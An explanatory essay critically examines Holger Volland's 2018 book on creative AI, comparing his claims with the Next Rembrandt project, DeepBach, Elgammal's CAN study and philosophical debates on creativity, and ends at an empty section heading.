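# Holger Volland on machine creativity in "Die kreative Macht der Maschinen"

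## Who is Holger Volland, and what is the book about?

Holger Volland is a German information scientist and media executive who writes about the effect of digital technology on culture. His *Die kreative Macht der Maschinen* (2018), in English "The Creative Power of Machines", is a book for general readers about artificial intelligence (AI) that paints, composes and writes. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued for decades over whether a machine can be creative. Volland came to the question from the book trade, with the practical worry that if people take to a program's stories and conversation as readily as to a human being's, whoever owns the program gains influence over what they feel and think. The book therefore covers voice assistants, matchmaking and elections as well as art.

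### From Pixelpark to brand eins

Volland's mother worked in a bookshop in Nuremberg, and his father, an IT specialist, gave him his first computer, a Commodore 64. Volland says he has spent his working life since the age of twenty persuading people to join in the digitalisation of the world. He started at Pixelpark, where he worked in Berlin and New York. Pixelpark was one of the first multimedia agencies, according to marbet, which produced a podcast with him.

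Volland held management posts at the agencies Pixelpark, Metadesign and Leipziger & Partner, then spent ten years as a vice president of the Frankfurt Book Fair, where he ran business development and sales, according to the press release brand eins (2022) issued when it appointed him to its board. The Hamburg company publishes the monthly business magazine brand eins, and he joined its two founders, Gabriele Fischer and Susanne Risch, as chair. He still has the job, according to Freelance Unlocked's *Holger Volland*, a speaker's profile for a talk he gave on 11 June 2026, which lists him as chief executive. In May 2024 Rowohlt published his second, much shorter book on AI, *OVERLOAD* (128 pages), about the growing mass of machine-made media and how to tell what in it is real.

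### The parcel for stand Q 103

The first book began on a Tuesday evening in autumn 2016, the day before the Book Fair opened. Volland was standing in a new area for digital culture when a courier arrived with a large, flat bundle in bubble wrap. He signed for it, noticed how light it was, and carried it to an easel at its stand. It was for an event the next day, but he could not resist unwrapping it. He found a Rembrandt portrait of a young man with a beard, a white pleated collar and a broad-brimmed hat. The ridges of paint felt like plastic when he ran his fingers over them.

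In a project called The Next Rembrandt, software analysed Rembrandt's portraits and a 3D printer produced a new one in ink, showing a man who had never existed. Volland writes that this was the first time a piece of technology had shaken his confidence in technology. He had more or less got used to machines taking over simple work, but here a program had determined the expression on an invented man's face. He wondered whether people were about to miss the moment when technology goes too far, or whether he had simply seen too many films like *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

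It is a good scene, and Volland tells it for suspense, but it supports only modest conclusions. He says he is no expert on baroque art and would never have picked the picture out on a museum wall, so the episode shows how such a portrait strikes an interested layman.

He then read for almost a year, talked to engineers, scientists, artists and musicians, and asked people in his own network online what they hoped and feared from AI. He reports that his mood swung between euphoria and dread. The Book Fair gave a slightly different account of the book's origin when it introduced an English extract, Volland's *Why Artificial Intelligence determines what we feel and think* (2018). It traced the book to two years of conversations with experts from THE ARTS+, the fair's festival for the creative industries. The two accounts are broadly compatible, although only about fourteen months passed between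 the evening at the fair and the typesetting of the book. The English extract also contains a translation error. Volland wrote that creative programs turn out, on close inspection, to be widespread already, but the translator put "at first glance", which is nearly the opposite.

### What the book covers

Beltz (Weinheim and Basel) published the book as a 253-page hardback at €19.95. The subtitle means "Why artificial intelligences determine what we will feel and think tomorrow". Volland calls the plural "quite unscientific" but uses it deliberately, because individual programs have become so independent in their own fields that they seem to him to behave like living beings, and he thinks they deserve to be written about as persons. This makes the book lively to read, but it also assumes part of what a sceptic would dispute, since describing a program as an author leaves little room for the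 people who built it.

The German National Library files the book under social sciences, sociology and anthropology, according to the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's entry for *Die kreative Macht der Maschinen*. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a catalogue of more than two dozen German books on AI, similarly lists it under "Society", beside works on surveillance in China and the decline of democracy. Machine creativity, the subject named in Volland's title, also appears in at least one other book in the catalogue, a survey by the journalist Manuela Lenzen that discusses whether a machine can write poetry, compose or paint.

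Beltz offers pages 9 to 32 for free, covering the whole introduction, "Rembrandt awakes as an algorithm", and the first eight pages of a chapter on language. The remaining 220 or so pages are for sale only, and public information about them comes mainly from a few promotional summaries. A cross-reference in the language chapter shows that chapter 4 deals with relationships. The Frankfurter Buchmesse entry adds the "improvement" of the human body and gamification, the use of game devices such as points and levels outside games. Beltz's *Why artificial intelligence dictates what we will think and feel tomorrow*, a notice for foreign publishers that records a sale of rights to Turkey, mentions music, the senses and the search for a partner. The topics furthest from the arts appear in the blurb of the e-book edition of *Die kreative Macht der Maschinen*, which mentions AI that keeps people away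 from the polling station and AI that detects mental illness from a voice on the telephone.

The opening of the language chapter is typical of how Volland moves from art to power. As a boy he asked his mother whether she had read every book in her shop. She laughed and said that one would have to live for several thousand years to do that. Four decades later, he writes that programs now take in hundreds of thousands of literary works, and the reasons he gives are commercial. A machine that has processed novels can talk as people talk to each other, and so replace call-centre staff. It can also learn more about people than an anthropologist could, and produce text more cheaply. Volland says he finds a talking know-it-all machine exciting. But he also writes that readers feel Shakespeare understood them because he was one of them, and he asks what happens when a computer writes about human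 weaknesses while it works for a bank or a public authority.

### The grandmother and the cash machine

At the end of the introduction, Volland writes that he wants to show the opportunities and dangers of creative programs, separate what is already happening from what is still a dream, and help readers decide for themselves when they do *not* want to use what these programs offer. He says that readers need at least a rough idea of how the programs work and influence people, along with transparency, control, and a say for citizens, politics and society. He considers it impossible to stop the technology because the business is too big, the data too tempting for politicians and the convenience too great for users. He adds that such attempts have never worked.

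Volland opens with a story about his grandmother, who refused to use her bank's new cash machine. She said she was not so daft as to get money out of a machine when there was no human being there to help her if it cheated her. Volland, who knows the features of a new iPhone months before it goes on sale, tells this as a joke at her expense. Fifteen pages later, he closes by giving her some credit. If people leave decisions to machines alone, he writes, she would be a little bit right that there is nobody left to hold responsible.

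She actually complained that no one would help her, but he has turned this into a complaint that no one would answer for the damage. The change matters because a cash machine is a poor example of the second problem. The bank owns it, somebody wrote its rules, and a customer whose money goes missing knows whom to sue. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody wrote the rule that did the harm, which Volland thinks is the case with programs that learn. He describes them as black boxes because people see the task and the solution, but even specialists often cannot tell why the program took the path it did. Transparency and control address that worry directly, but the introduction gives them a single sentence and proposes no law or authority to bring them about.

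### How a program learns a new word

Volland explains a few terms, most of which he uses in their ordinary sense. He defines AI as any technology that does what people used to think only human intelligence could do, such as recognising patterns or translating. *Strong AI* would be a machine capable of every intellectual task a human can do, and he says it exists only in theory. All AI in use when he wrote was *weak AI*, which masters single fields. "Weak" refers to breadth, and he points out that such a program often beats people easily within its field.

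An *algorithm* is an unambiguous set of instructions for solving a problem, so a cooking recipe is a simple one. A car's satnav usually runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which treats the map as a set of connected points and finds the quickest route between two of them. A programmer can write down every step of such a procedure. In *machine learning*, the programmer leaves the decisive rules open, and the program derives them from examples. In Volland's illustration, a program shown hundreds of thousands of pictures of houses forms an increasingly exact pattern of what people call a house.

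Volland's best example is the spam filter. An old-fashioned filter follows a fixed rule, such as treating every e-mail that contains the word "Viagra" as spam. A doctor then loses a newsletter with a scientific article about the drug, while a spammer who writes "Blaupille" ("blue pill") instead still reaches millions of inboxes. A filter that learns starts with no such rule. It analyses huge numbers of messages every day and records what happens to them. If a message is full of medical terms and free of phrases like "Order now!", it is probably not spam, and the filter lets it through. If many people move messages with the word "Blaupille" to the spam folder within a short time, the filter starts to treat the word as a warning sign, without a programmer having to think of it.

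The filter produces a probability, which is what Volland means when he calls the solutions of creative programs "probability-based". But the example also shows that he is wrong to say that learning software draws up its rules completely autonomously. The filter learns the new word only because thousands of people have sorted their mail by hand, labeling the bad messages with their clicks.

Volland credits the advance to *artificial neural networks*, which he describes as replicas of the human brain, though he admits this is a simplification and "inspired by the brain" would be more accurate. Such a network consists of many small arithmetic units in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. During training, the program compares the network's final answer with the right one and adjusts all the weights slightly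 to reduce the error. It repeats this with further examples, often millions of times. The resulting rule consists only of those weights. Volland's term "black box" is fair because an engineer can print out every number and still not know why a message went into the spam folder. But he overstates the networks' role, since spam filters that learned from simple word counts were already common in the early 2000s.

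### A book from December 2017

Every page of the free sample carries the typesetter's stamp of 19 December 2017. ChatGPT and programs that turn a typed description into a picture were still almost five years away, and Volland assures his readers that talking to Siri or Alexa will soon stop feeling strange. In late 2026, a single general-purpose system can write long stories, hold a spoken conversation, program and make pictures on request. Such a system doesn't fit his description of weak AI as the mastery of single fields, so his statements about what "AI" can and cannot do should be read as describing the AI of 2017.

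No independent review of the book has come to light, so its critical reception is hard to judge. The Frankfurter Buchmesse catalogue praises it as vivid and rich in examples, but the fair was Volland's employer. According to Beltz, his message is that learning machines can enrich people's lives and leave them in charge, provided people wake up and look at the technology critically. The cultural world did take some notice. Stiftung Niedersachsen's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kunst und Kultur*, the volume of a conference held on 15 and 16 May 2019, includes a separate, later essay by Volland with "Die kreative Macht der Maschinen" in its title.

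## Why does Volland call programs that learn from existing works creative?

Volland gives his verdict on the Rembrandt program before most of his argument for it. What astonished him about the portrait, Volland writes, was that it copied no existing picture, since Rembrandt could never have seen a man who did not exist. Two pages later he concedes that a program is no great master just because it can store Rembrandt's portraits, evaluate them and carry their features over to new pictures. It develops no style of its own and only imitates an old one. He calls it "quite creative" all the same, because it invents a new picture. Only then does he turn to how artists learn. In logical order, his argument runs like this:

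1. Great masters began by studying and copying their models as well as they could, and became independent afterwards.
2. Programs learn in the same way, by deriving rules from many examples.
3. What they then produce is new, and not a copy of any of the examples.
4. So a program can be quite creative in inventing a picture even if it has no style of its own.

Volland puts the first step as a question, but art history supports it. Rembrandt's *Balaam and the Ass* of 1626 closely follows a painting by his teacher, Pieter Lastman. However, people admire Rembrandt for what he did after his apprenticeship, and Volland compares the programs to apprentices still learning their craft in a kind of virtual academy. A pupil who copies well may not become an original painter. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect creative programs one day, but it doesn't show that the existing ones are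 creative.

The second step is imprecise. Volland writes that programs learn just as people do, but no child needs hundreds of thousands of pictures to recognise a house. He also says that machines can now learn without people constantly feeding them data, although in the language chapter he describes people feeding them hundreds of thousands of literary works.

Volland's case then rests mostly on newness, which is easy to achieve. Anyone who shuffles a pack of cards thoroughly has almost certainly produced an order that no pack has ever been in before. The philosopher Dieter Mersch likewise says in *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) that something new can arise by chance. Volland himself wavers on whether the portrait is new, insisting that it is no copy but listing "copying Rembrandts" two pages later among the things weak AI can do. His introduction never defines creativity,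 but his 2019 essay defines it as the trained ability to make something original that ideally is also useful. By that definition, a new picture should also be useful, and somebody has to judge whether it is.

### A spam filter and two chess programs

Volland calls these programs Creative Artificial Intelligence (in German *Kreative Künstliche Intelligenz*, or KKI). He means AI applications that make their own creative works and can produce music, images or designs. This definition is circular because it uses "creative" to explain "creative". The definition in the English extract from his book is not circular, because the translator wrote "original creations" instead.

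Six pages later, he applies the name to a much wider group, including programs that hold conversations and start or end relationships. He does so because these programs take on tasks that only human creativity could solve before, and because they develop their own ways of reaching a solution without a programmer's help, which makes them black boxes even to experts. In the book, he writes that one can "possibly" use the name in good conscience. In his essay for Stiftung Niedersachsen's 2019 volume, he drops both "possibly" and the point about how the programs reach solutions, then asks whether they are really creative or only imitate human creativity.

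Volland's own example of a spam filter fits the second reason, because the filter learns new warning words without a programmer and can be a black box. But sorting junk mail takes patience and little creativity. A program can therefore find its own method, even one that experts can't follow, without doing anything people would call creative.

Chess gives the opposite result. Before computers played well, people saw brilliant games as works of imagination, and tournaments gave prizes for beauty. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching around 200 million positions a second and rating them by criteria that its engineers had largely set by hand. It did what had seemed to require human creativity, but by a method its builders understood.

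One can conclude either that Deep Blue was creative or that chess never needed as much creativity as people thought. Mersch takes the second view, since he thinks chess calls for elaborate combinatorics and not for boldly breaking rules. In the same volume as Volland's essay, the journalist Manuela Lenzen reports a paradox that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described, in which people stop counting a task as intelligent and call it mere mechanism as soon as a machine manages it. The same can happen with creativity, so Volland needs to do more than point to a task that used to be reserved for people. He would also have to show that the task still takes creativity when a machine does it differently.

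AlphaZero fits both of Volland's reasons better. DeepMind presented it in December 2017, the month his book went to the typesetter. It started with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and arrived at sacrifices that grandmasters admired. No programmer had written its strategy. It also had no human games to learn from, so the argument about copying the masters does not apply to it.

Volland's reason about solution paths is the more useful of his two, provided one separates the two claims it contains. The first is that nobody wrote the solution, which matters because it answers Ada Lovelace's 1843 objection that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. The second, that nobody can trace the solution, matters much less, because the portrait would be no less creative if an engineer could explain every brushstroke.

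### Learning that stops

Volland also writes that programs can create mainly because they learn constantly and so keep improving their results. This is true of the spam filter, which gets new mail every day. It explains the portrait poorly, because Rembrandt died in 1669 and there are no new paintings to learn from. Lenzen notes that training usually continues only until a system works reliably. After that, many systems run with fixed weights. The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, could write a new poem for each user even though its weights did not change during conversations.

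Volland gives a better account in his essay, where he writes that once a system has learned how to compose a Bach chorale, it can produce endless variations. On this account, the system learns first and can keep producing works after it has stopped learning.

### Five notes from Charles Ives

In his introduction, Volland writes about copying, patterns and rules. He doesn't describe creativity there as recombination, or taking existing material apart and joining the pieces in a new way, although readers often sum up such arguments like that. In his 2019 essay, the idea appears only in a quotation from Florian Dohmann, who programmed a system for the Berlin painter Roman Lipski.

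The two ideas overlap, but a program that has learned a rule, such as how far apart Rembrandt set the eyes, can apply it without reusing any piece of an old picture. Recombination in the strict sense reuses the pieces themselves. The American composer David Cope wrote software that imitates composers in this way, and the AI researcher Kai-Uwe Kühnberger explains the method in Stiftung Niedersachsen's volume. Cope starts with a body of music in one style, such as Bach's chorales or Beethoven's piano sonatas. The program breaks it down into motifs, rhythms, phrases and themes. It then identifies the features that the works share and uses them to join the fragments into a new whole. Kühnberger finds the likeness to the originals remarkable, but regards the results more as simulations of existing styles than as creative new works.

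His example compares two sequences of five notes. In Charles Ives's *The Unanswered Question*, the trumpet plays B flat, C sharp, E, E flat and C. The bass line of Michael Jackson's "Bad", moved up a semitone into B flat minor, goes B flat, D flat, E flat, E and F. (C sharp and D flat are the same key on a piano.) To get from Ives to Jackson, one swaps E and E flat, brings all the notes within one octave, changes the rhythm and replaces the final C with F.

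So one note in five doesn't come from Ives. The example also leaves out the hardest part, which is choosing the right sequence. Five different notes can be arranged in 120 orders, and allowing one of them to be exchanged for another of the twelve notes in the octave raises the number of possible sequences to 4,320, before any decision about rhythm. Kühnberger can pick out the right one because he already knows "Bad", whereas a composer or a composing program has to recognise a good bass line without having heard it before.

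In another, more impressive example of his, a research group to which he belonged built a system that blends two ways of ending a phrase, one popular in the Baroque and one from older church music. In C major, the system takes D flat and F from the older ending and B from the Baroque one, and builds a new chord around them, a D flat seventh that resolves to C. Neither old ending contains this chord. Jazz musicians, who arrived at it centuries after the Baroque, call it a tritone substitution. The researchers knew jazz and chose what to put in. Still, combining *properties* of old material can produce a result that rearranging the old chords would not.

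### Which kind of creativity?

Kühnberger cites the British philosopher Margaret Boden for the idea that creativity is essentially recombination, but Boden thought it involved more and distinguished three kinds. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. *Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted style or set of rules and finds possibilities that nobody had noticed. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of her examples is Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the home key that Western composers had relied on for centuries.

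Volland's argument supports calling the program creative in the exploratory sense. The portrait is a new work within the range of possibilities Rembrandt established, and Volland concedes that the program has no style of its own, so he cannot claim that it transformed anything. Boden counted exploration as real creativity, and most professional painters and composers spend their careers on it. "Quite creative" is therefore a reasonable description. Exploration would not be enough to support Volland's further suggestion that powerful computers may soon be the successors of Rembrandt and Van Gogh.

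Mersch would not grant even that. He thinks that computer scientists who define creativity as the production of new, surprising or interesting patterns have missed what makes something art. In his view art is always art about art, because a work also takes a position on what art has been until then and shifts it. He calls this reflexivity. A program that analyses the style of existing works and varies it statistically continues what is there and departs from it only by chance, whereas an artist's leap has a direction because it responds to the conditions under which people live. Mersch thinks creativity cannot be separated from this reflection, so for him a program that only varies a style lacks both.

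In *Kann KI Kunst?*, Mersch (2025) extends the criticism to newer image generators. He writes that they repeat the conventions of older pictures, such as the rectangular window on a scene and the privileged position of the viewer, whereas an artist might break with them. He also notes that the Rembrandt software would have suggested a different portrait if run again, so nothing about this portrait was necessary.

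Mersch's objection is a serious one to calling the portrait art. If it were applied to creativity, however, it would also exclude much human work. A competent pupil in Rembrandt's workshop did not change what painting was, and most people who write a good pop song do not change what music is. Mersch openly wants a strong concept of art and may be content with that result. But Volland claimed only that the program was quite creative in inventing a picture, and Mersch's standard is too high for that claim.

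Researchers who build such systems often avoid the dispute by letting an audience decide. Kühnberger quotes a 2012 definition by Geraint Wiggins and Simon Colton, who describe their field as the study and construction of systems that take on particular responsibilities and show "behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". By this definition, what happens inside the machine doesn't settle whether it is creative. The AI researcher Kristian Kersting makes a similar argument in the Goethe-Institut's *I don't see why machines can't be creative*. He compares the question to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human being. Kersting would regard that as great progress, though he adds that there is no artificial Jeff Koons yet.

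The definition has the advantage of being testable, but much depends on the word "unbiased". An observer who doesn't know how a picture was made can judge only its appearance, while one who knows a machine made it may judge it more harshly or be more impressed. Kühnberger himself writes at one point of a "naive" observer, who is easier to satisfy. Mersch rejects the whole approach and considers it misleading to judge such pictures by their appearance alone, without asking how they were made and what art means to people.

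### The Unique Games proof

Mathematics now offers a strong counterexample to the suspicion behind much of this, that a program which learns from existing work can only rearrange it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture, which implies that for a large group of optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a famous class of problems for which nobody knows a fast solution. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

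Aaronson is married to Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She read the paper that night and found it horribly written, with unclear passages and irrelevant citations. But she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of writing out a solution with so much redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. She called the new code "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the short code that researchers already had.

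This was her first reading of the proof, at a time when hardly anyone had understood it. But few people were better placed to recognise a familiar construction, and she did not recognise this one. Every proof consists of known symbols in a new order, so the program rearranged existing mathematics only in the sense that Khot and Moshkovitz do too, and "rearranging" in that sense does not distinguish machines from people.

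The case also bears on Mersch's 2019 argument that mathematics depends on creative inventions which no algorithm can supply. He relied on theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing about what formal systems and computers cannot do. Those theorems remain valid, and Mersch admitted that they do not settle what machines can achieve. But it has become hard to keep expecting that a program will not come up with a fundamentally new construction.

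It doesn't follow that a program could do the same in painting, because nobody has a way to check a portrait as a computer checks a proof. A proof is right or wrong, so companies can train a model on problems with checkable answers, in addition to human writing, and reward it for whatever works, however strange it looks. Aaronson limits his conclusion to people who care about solving "crisply-stated problems", and Moshkovitz imagines a future in which mathematicians supply the vision and AI helps to check and carry out their ideas.

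### A second Copernicus?

Volland ends his introduction by asking whether we face a second Copernican turn. People once found it hard to accept that the earth is not the centre of the universe, until Copernicus corrected the error. Volland asks whether we are now refusing to see that we are not the only beings who can make art and culture. He also asks whether algorithms show, after two hundred thousand years of human history, that we are less unique than we thought. The remark about the successors of Rembrandt and Van Gogh is also a question, and he qualifies it with "perhaps".

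In the same passage, Volland also plainly asserts that everything suggests we had better get used to the idea quickly, and that machines are just now taking the step into cultural independence. His great masters took that step after they had finished copying. The only program he has described in any detail by this point has, by his own account, no style of its own, so he has given no example of a machine taking the step.

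If his argument held, people would no longer be the only ones who can make a new picture in an established style. That would be a loss for a self-image that, he says, rests on the belief that only humans create. Kersting notices the same unease and says that people are used to being "the culmination of creation". Volland goes further and imagines that future generations will smile at how painful it was for us to learn that our brains and feelings are not unique, and that we are replaceable. But his argument never dealt with feelings. Nor does being replaceable follow from not being unique, since two painters can both be creative without either being able to take the other's place.

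The comparison with Copernicus is also weak because astronomers could eventually settle by observation whether the earth moves, whereas whether a program is creative depends partly on how people choose to use the word. According to Lenzen, Turing thought the same about machine intelligence and expected people to be used to talking about thinking machines by 2000. Volland's readers can likewise get used to the term "Creative Artificial Intelligence" well before they decide whether he is right.

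## What did the programs in his examples do, and what did people do?

Volland writes that a Creative Artificial Intelligence thought up the man in the Rembrandt portrait and handled the composition, lighting and facial expression. The people who made the picture say they decided what sort of man it would show, and how the light would fall on him, before they had a finished face. Most of Volland's other examples, from around 2016 and 2017, also involved more human work than he reports, though the amount varies widely.

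### The man in the black hat

The portrait began as advertising for the Dutch bank ING, which sponsors art and wanted to look innovative. ING turned to its agency, J. Walter Thompson Amsterdam. According to Microsoft's *The Next Rembrandt*, the agency's Bas Korsten had read about archaeologists who reconstructed the face of Jesus from three skulls and wondered whether something similar would work for a painter. Microsoft supplied the computing power. Delft University of Technology and two museums, the Mauritshuis and the Rembrandt House, advised the project.

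According to J. Walter Thompson Amsterdam's press release, the team first analysed all 346 known Rembrandt paintings from 3D scans and digital files. It chose to make a portrait because Rembrandt painted more portraits than anything else, and it worked with Rembrandt experts to group the people in them. The resulting subject was a white man between thirty and forty with facial hair, black clothes, a white collar and a hat, facing right.

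Press reports disagreed about who had picked the portrait's sitter. CIO's *AI just 3D printed a brand-new Rembrandt, and it's shockingly good* credited the algorithm, as Volland does, while Fortune (2016) credited the researchers and curators. Both are partly right. The agency's entry for an advertising prize, Cannes Lions' *The Next Rembrandt* (2016), describes a database of age, gender, ethnicity and costume, which the agency used to find the statistically most representative sitter. Newsweek adds that the team concentrated on the years from 1632 to 1642 and wanted the most average Rembrandt, not the perfect one. So a computer helped with the counting, but people had already decided what to count and that the sitter should be the most common type, which left little to invent.

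The team also planned the lighting. Oliver, who interviewed the project's technology director, Emmanuel Flores, for *Creating a new Rembrandt with big data*, lists a single strong light from above among the team's goals.

The software did more of the work on the face. A face-recognition program located over sixty points in a painting and measured the distances between them. From these measurements it worked out the shapes Rembrandt typically gave to eyes, noses and mouths, generated new ones in the same manner, and the team's software put them together in his usual proportions. Flores told Oliver that the team had directed the system's attention by filtering the data, but "We weren't controlling the output, that was all down to the machine". He was surprised by details such as a small moustache. (The team had asked for facial hair, so the surprise can only have been about that particular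 moustache.)

The agency describes no separate step for choosing an expression, so the expression presumably came with the eyes and the mouth. Although the face was close to an average, Volland thought he saw mockery in it when he stood in front of the picture, and he wondered what inner conflict drove the man.

It is also uncertain how much of the picture's fine detail is new. The agency says that its 148 million pixels are "based on" 168,263 fragments of Rembrandt's paintings, but Oliver writes that the picture is made up of those fragments. If Oliver is right, the portrait is partly a collage, and Volland's description of it as a completely independent work needs qualifying. According to Science Gallery Dublin's *The Next Rembrandt*, it is unclear how much the computer generated by itself and how much designers and artisans did.

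The Delft researchers helped make a height map of the surface, which records how thick the paint is at each point. The brushstroke patterns came from X-ray scans of real Rembrandts. A printer then laid down thirteen layers of ink that hardens under ultraviolet light. The project took over eighteen months and produced 150 gigabytes of graphics by the agency's count. Flores says rendering the final image took 500 hours.

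Volland supports his high opinion of the result by quoting the art historian Gary Schwartz. In Volland's version, Schwartz told the developers that they had *succeeded* in identifying the features that make a Rembrandt a Rembrandt. Schwartz is considerably more reserved in the press release, where he praises the attempt, crediting the developers with "setting themselves to identify" those features, and adds that no one will claim Rembrandt can be reduced to an algorithm.

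Newsweek quotes Jonathan Jones, who writes on art for *The Guardian*, as calling the portrait a "horrible, tasteless, insensitive and soulless travesty" of human creativity. Apollo's *Very clever software, but not great art* is more useful because its critic judges the portrait itself. He finds that it doesn't quite work but sees no harm in the exercise, which may teach people something about Rembrandt's technique. Schwartz also valued the exercise as a way of testing ideas about the paintings. Flores regarded the system as a tool and told Oliver that he was making a visualisation of data, not a Rembrandt.

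### A novel of a few pages

Volland's main literary example is *The Day a Computer Writes a Novel*, a Japanese novel that he says almost reached the final of the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi prize. In his account, it was written by an artificial intelligence that Hitoshi Matsubara of Future University Hakodate had trained to write novels. He reports that the judges liked the novel, praised its structure and found small weaknesses only in the characters.

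The prize is for very short fiction, with a limit of 10,000 Japanese characters in the general category, so the "novel" was a story of a few pages. Volland puts it in the penultimate round, but according to press reports from March 2016, it passed only the first of four. That was still a respectable result for a machine-assisted story in a year with about 1,450 entries, eleven of which involved a program. The remarks about structure and characters closely match what the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase said at a press conference about the project.

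People also did most of the writing. Matsubara's group decided on the plot and the characters. Satoshi Sato of Nagoya University, who built the text generator, gave it a story outline and a stock of phrases and sentence parts, and the program used these to assemble a consistent text. According to reports at the time, the human share was about 80 per cent. Volland then says that programs "like the one from Japan" learn from the best authors in history, but this program's story came from a handful of researchers. The closing lines he quotes, in which a computer discovers the joy of writing and stops working for people, were also based on a human idea.

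The book also mentions, in a single sentence, scripts that software had written for an episode of the sitcom *Friends*, a horror film and a short science-fiction film. Volland doesn't name the films, but the short one is almost certainly *Sunspring* (2016), for which Ross Goodwin trained a neural network on science-fiction screenplays. The network did write the dialogue, which is grammatical for a line or two at a time but makes very little sense. The director, Oscar Sharp, and his actors had to work out what the lines might mean, and much of the film's charm comes from the actors delivering them with complete conviction.

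### Bach, one note at a time

Volland discusses DeepBach in his 2019 essay for Stiftung Niedersachsen, not in the freely readable part of the book. He writes, accurately, that when given the melody of a chorale, the program completes the other voices itself, and he finds the results convincing. The task is comparable to Bach's own, since he also took existing hymn tunes and wrote the alto, tenor and bass parts.

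Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen (2016), in *DeepBach*, explain how it works. The program divides time into sixteenth notes. For every voice, each slot holds either a note or a sign that the previous note continues. The program also knows where in the beat a slot falls and where the phrases end. To harmonise a tune, it leaves the soprano alone and begins by filling the other three voices with random notes, which must sound dreadful. It then repeats three steps:

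1. It picks one of the lower voices and one moment in the piece at random.
2. It calculates how probable each possible note is at that point, given the surrounding notes in all four voices, up to four beats before and after.
3. It draws a note according to these probabilities and writes it in place of the old one.

The second step calculates p(V | rest, M), the probability of a note V given the other notes ("rest") and the information about beats and phrase endings (M). At first, the program has to fit a new bass note mainly to noise. Each replacement makes the surrounding notes a little more like Bach, so the program has more to base the next one on. Because it draws notes by chance and does not always take the most likely one, it can harmonise the same tune in many ways.

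Hadjeres and colleagues transposed 352 of Bach's chorales into other keys to get 2,503 pieces, and neural networks learned the probabilities from these. They did not write down the rules of harmony, whereas a 1988 system had needed about 300 of them. The researchers contributed the design, and they attribute their good results to the sign for a continuing note, because it lets the program change the pitch of a long note in one step. A user can also fix particular notes, rhythms or phrase endings and let the program fill in the rest.

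They tested it online with 1,272 people, of whom 365 were composition students or professional musicians. Each person heard twelve-second extracts and answered "Bach" or "Computer". About half of the votes on DeepBach's extracts were for Bach. Listeners recognised the real Bach more often than that, so they weren't merely guessing, and those with more musical training told the two apart better. Twelve seconds is short, although chorales last only about a minute and depend little on long-range structure.

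The order of preparation raises a further doubt. The paper describes transposing the pieces before dividing them into a training set and a checking set, and the test melodies came from the checking set. If the researchers worked in that order, the program could have learned from Bach's own harmonisation of a test melody in a different key.

Volland's essay also mentions two pop productions from the same research programme, the Beatles-like song "Daddy's Car" and the album *Hello World*. The software proposed musical material for both, and the French musician Benoît Carré, who records as Skygge, selected and arranged it. This fits Volland's description of the album as "AI-inspired".

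### The painters missing from Elgammal's test

Volland reports that the researcher Ahmed Elgammal showed a jury works by an AI that had learned from Abstract Expressionists, alongside abstract works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. The jury took 53 per cent of the AI's pictures for human work, but only 41 per cent of those from the fair. Both figures are correct, but Volland gets the AI's training data wrong and leaves out a result that weakens his account.

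In *CAN* (2017), Elgammal, Liu and colleagues trained their program on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, from the early Renaissance to Pop Art. Fewer than four per cent of these were Abstract Expressionist. The Abstract Expressionist paintings Volland remembers were mainly a comparison group in the test, which included 25 of them, many by famous artists. Viewers judged 85 per cent of those 25 to be human work.

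| Pictures | Judged human-made, first test | Judged human-made, second test | Liking (1–5), second test | Novelty (1–5), second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgammal's program | 53% | 75% | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.95 | 2.69 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.38 | 3.03 |

The human works in the first test had a combined score of 62 per cent, higher than the program's. The researchers recruited the "jury" of 18 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Before choosing 25 Art Basel paintings at random, they excluded any with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, to avoid giving the answer away. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it also removed the clearest signs that a person had made the paintings.

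In the second test, viewers answered five questions about each picture before saying who made it. The share of answers attributing the program's pictures to a human rose from 53 to 75 per cent, although the pictures were the same. The exact percentage therefore means little, but the ranking of the three groups did not change. Volland is right that the program's pictures scored higher than those from the art fair for novelty, complexity and liking, though viewers liked the Abstract Expressionists' pictures slightly better still.

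Volland uses the experiment only for its audience figures, which is a pity, because the program would have helped his case more than the Rembrandt does. In an ordinary *generative adversarial network*, one neural network, the generator, makes pictures, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real paintings. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator, so it ends up imitating what already exists. Elgammal and colleagues also trained the discriminator to recognise styles, and they penalised the generator heavily if a picture clearly belonged to one of them. The generator does best when the discriminator classifies a picture as art but gives all 25 styles the same probability, four per cent each.

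This program is meant to depart from the art it learned from. When the researchers removed the second demand, the pictures began to show hints of portraits and landscapes, which suggests that the penalty it imposed had been pushing the program into abstraction. The researchers had written that demand themselves, following the psychologist Colin Martindale's theory that artists keep making their work more novel, by as little as they can, because audiences get used to things. A painter may break with a style for many reasons, but the program did so only because its makers had built in that demand.

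In a third test, 21 viewers rated whether pictures looked very intentionally composed. The program's pictures averaged 3.3 out of 5, the Abstract Expressionists' 2.8 and the Art Basel painters' 2.5. The researchers had expected the reverse, and they admit that the meaning of such scores is debatable. At the least, a viewer's impression that a picture was composed intentionally is poor evidence that it was.

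### In Lipski's studio and on the telephone

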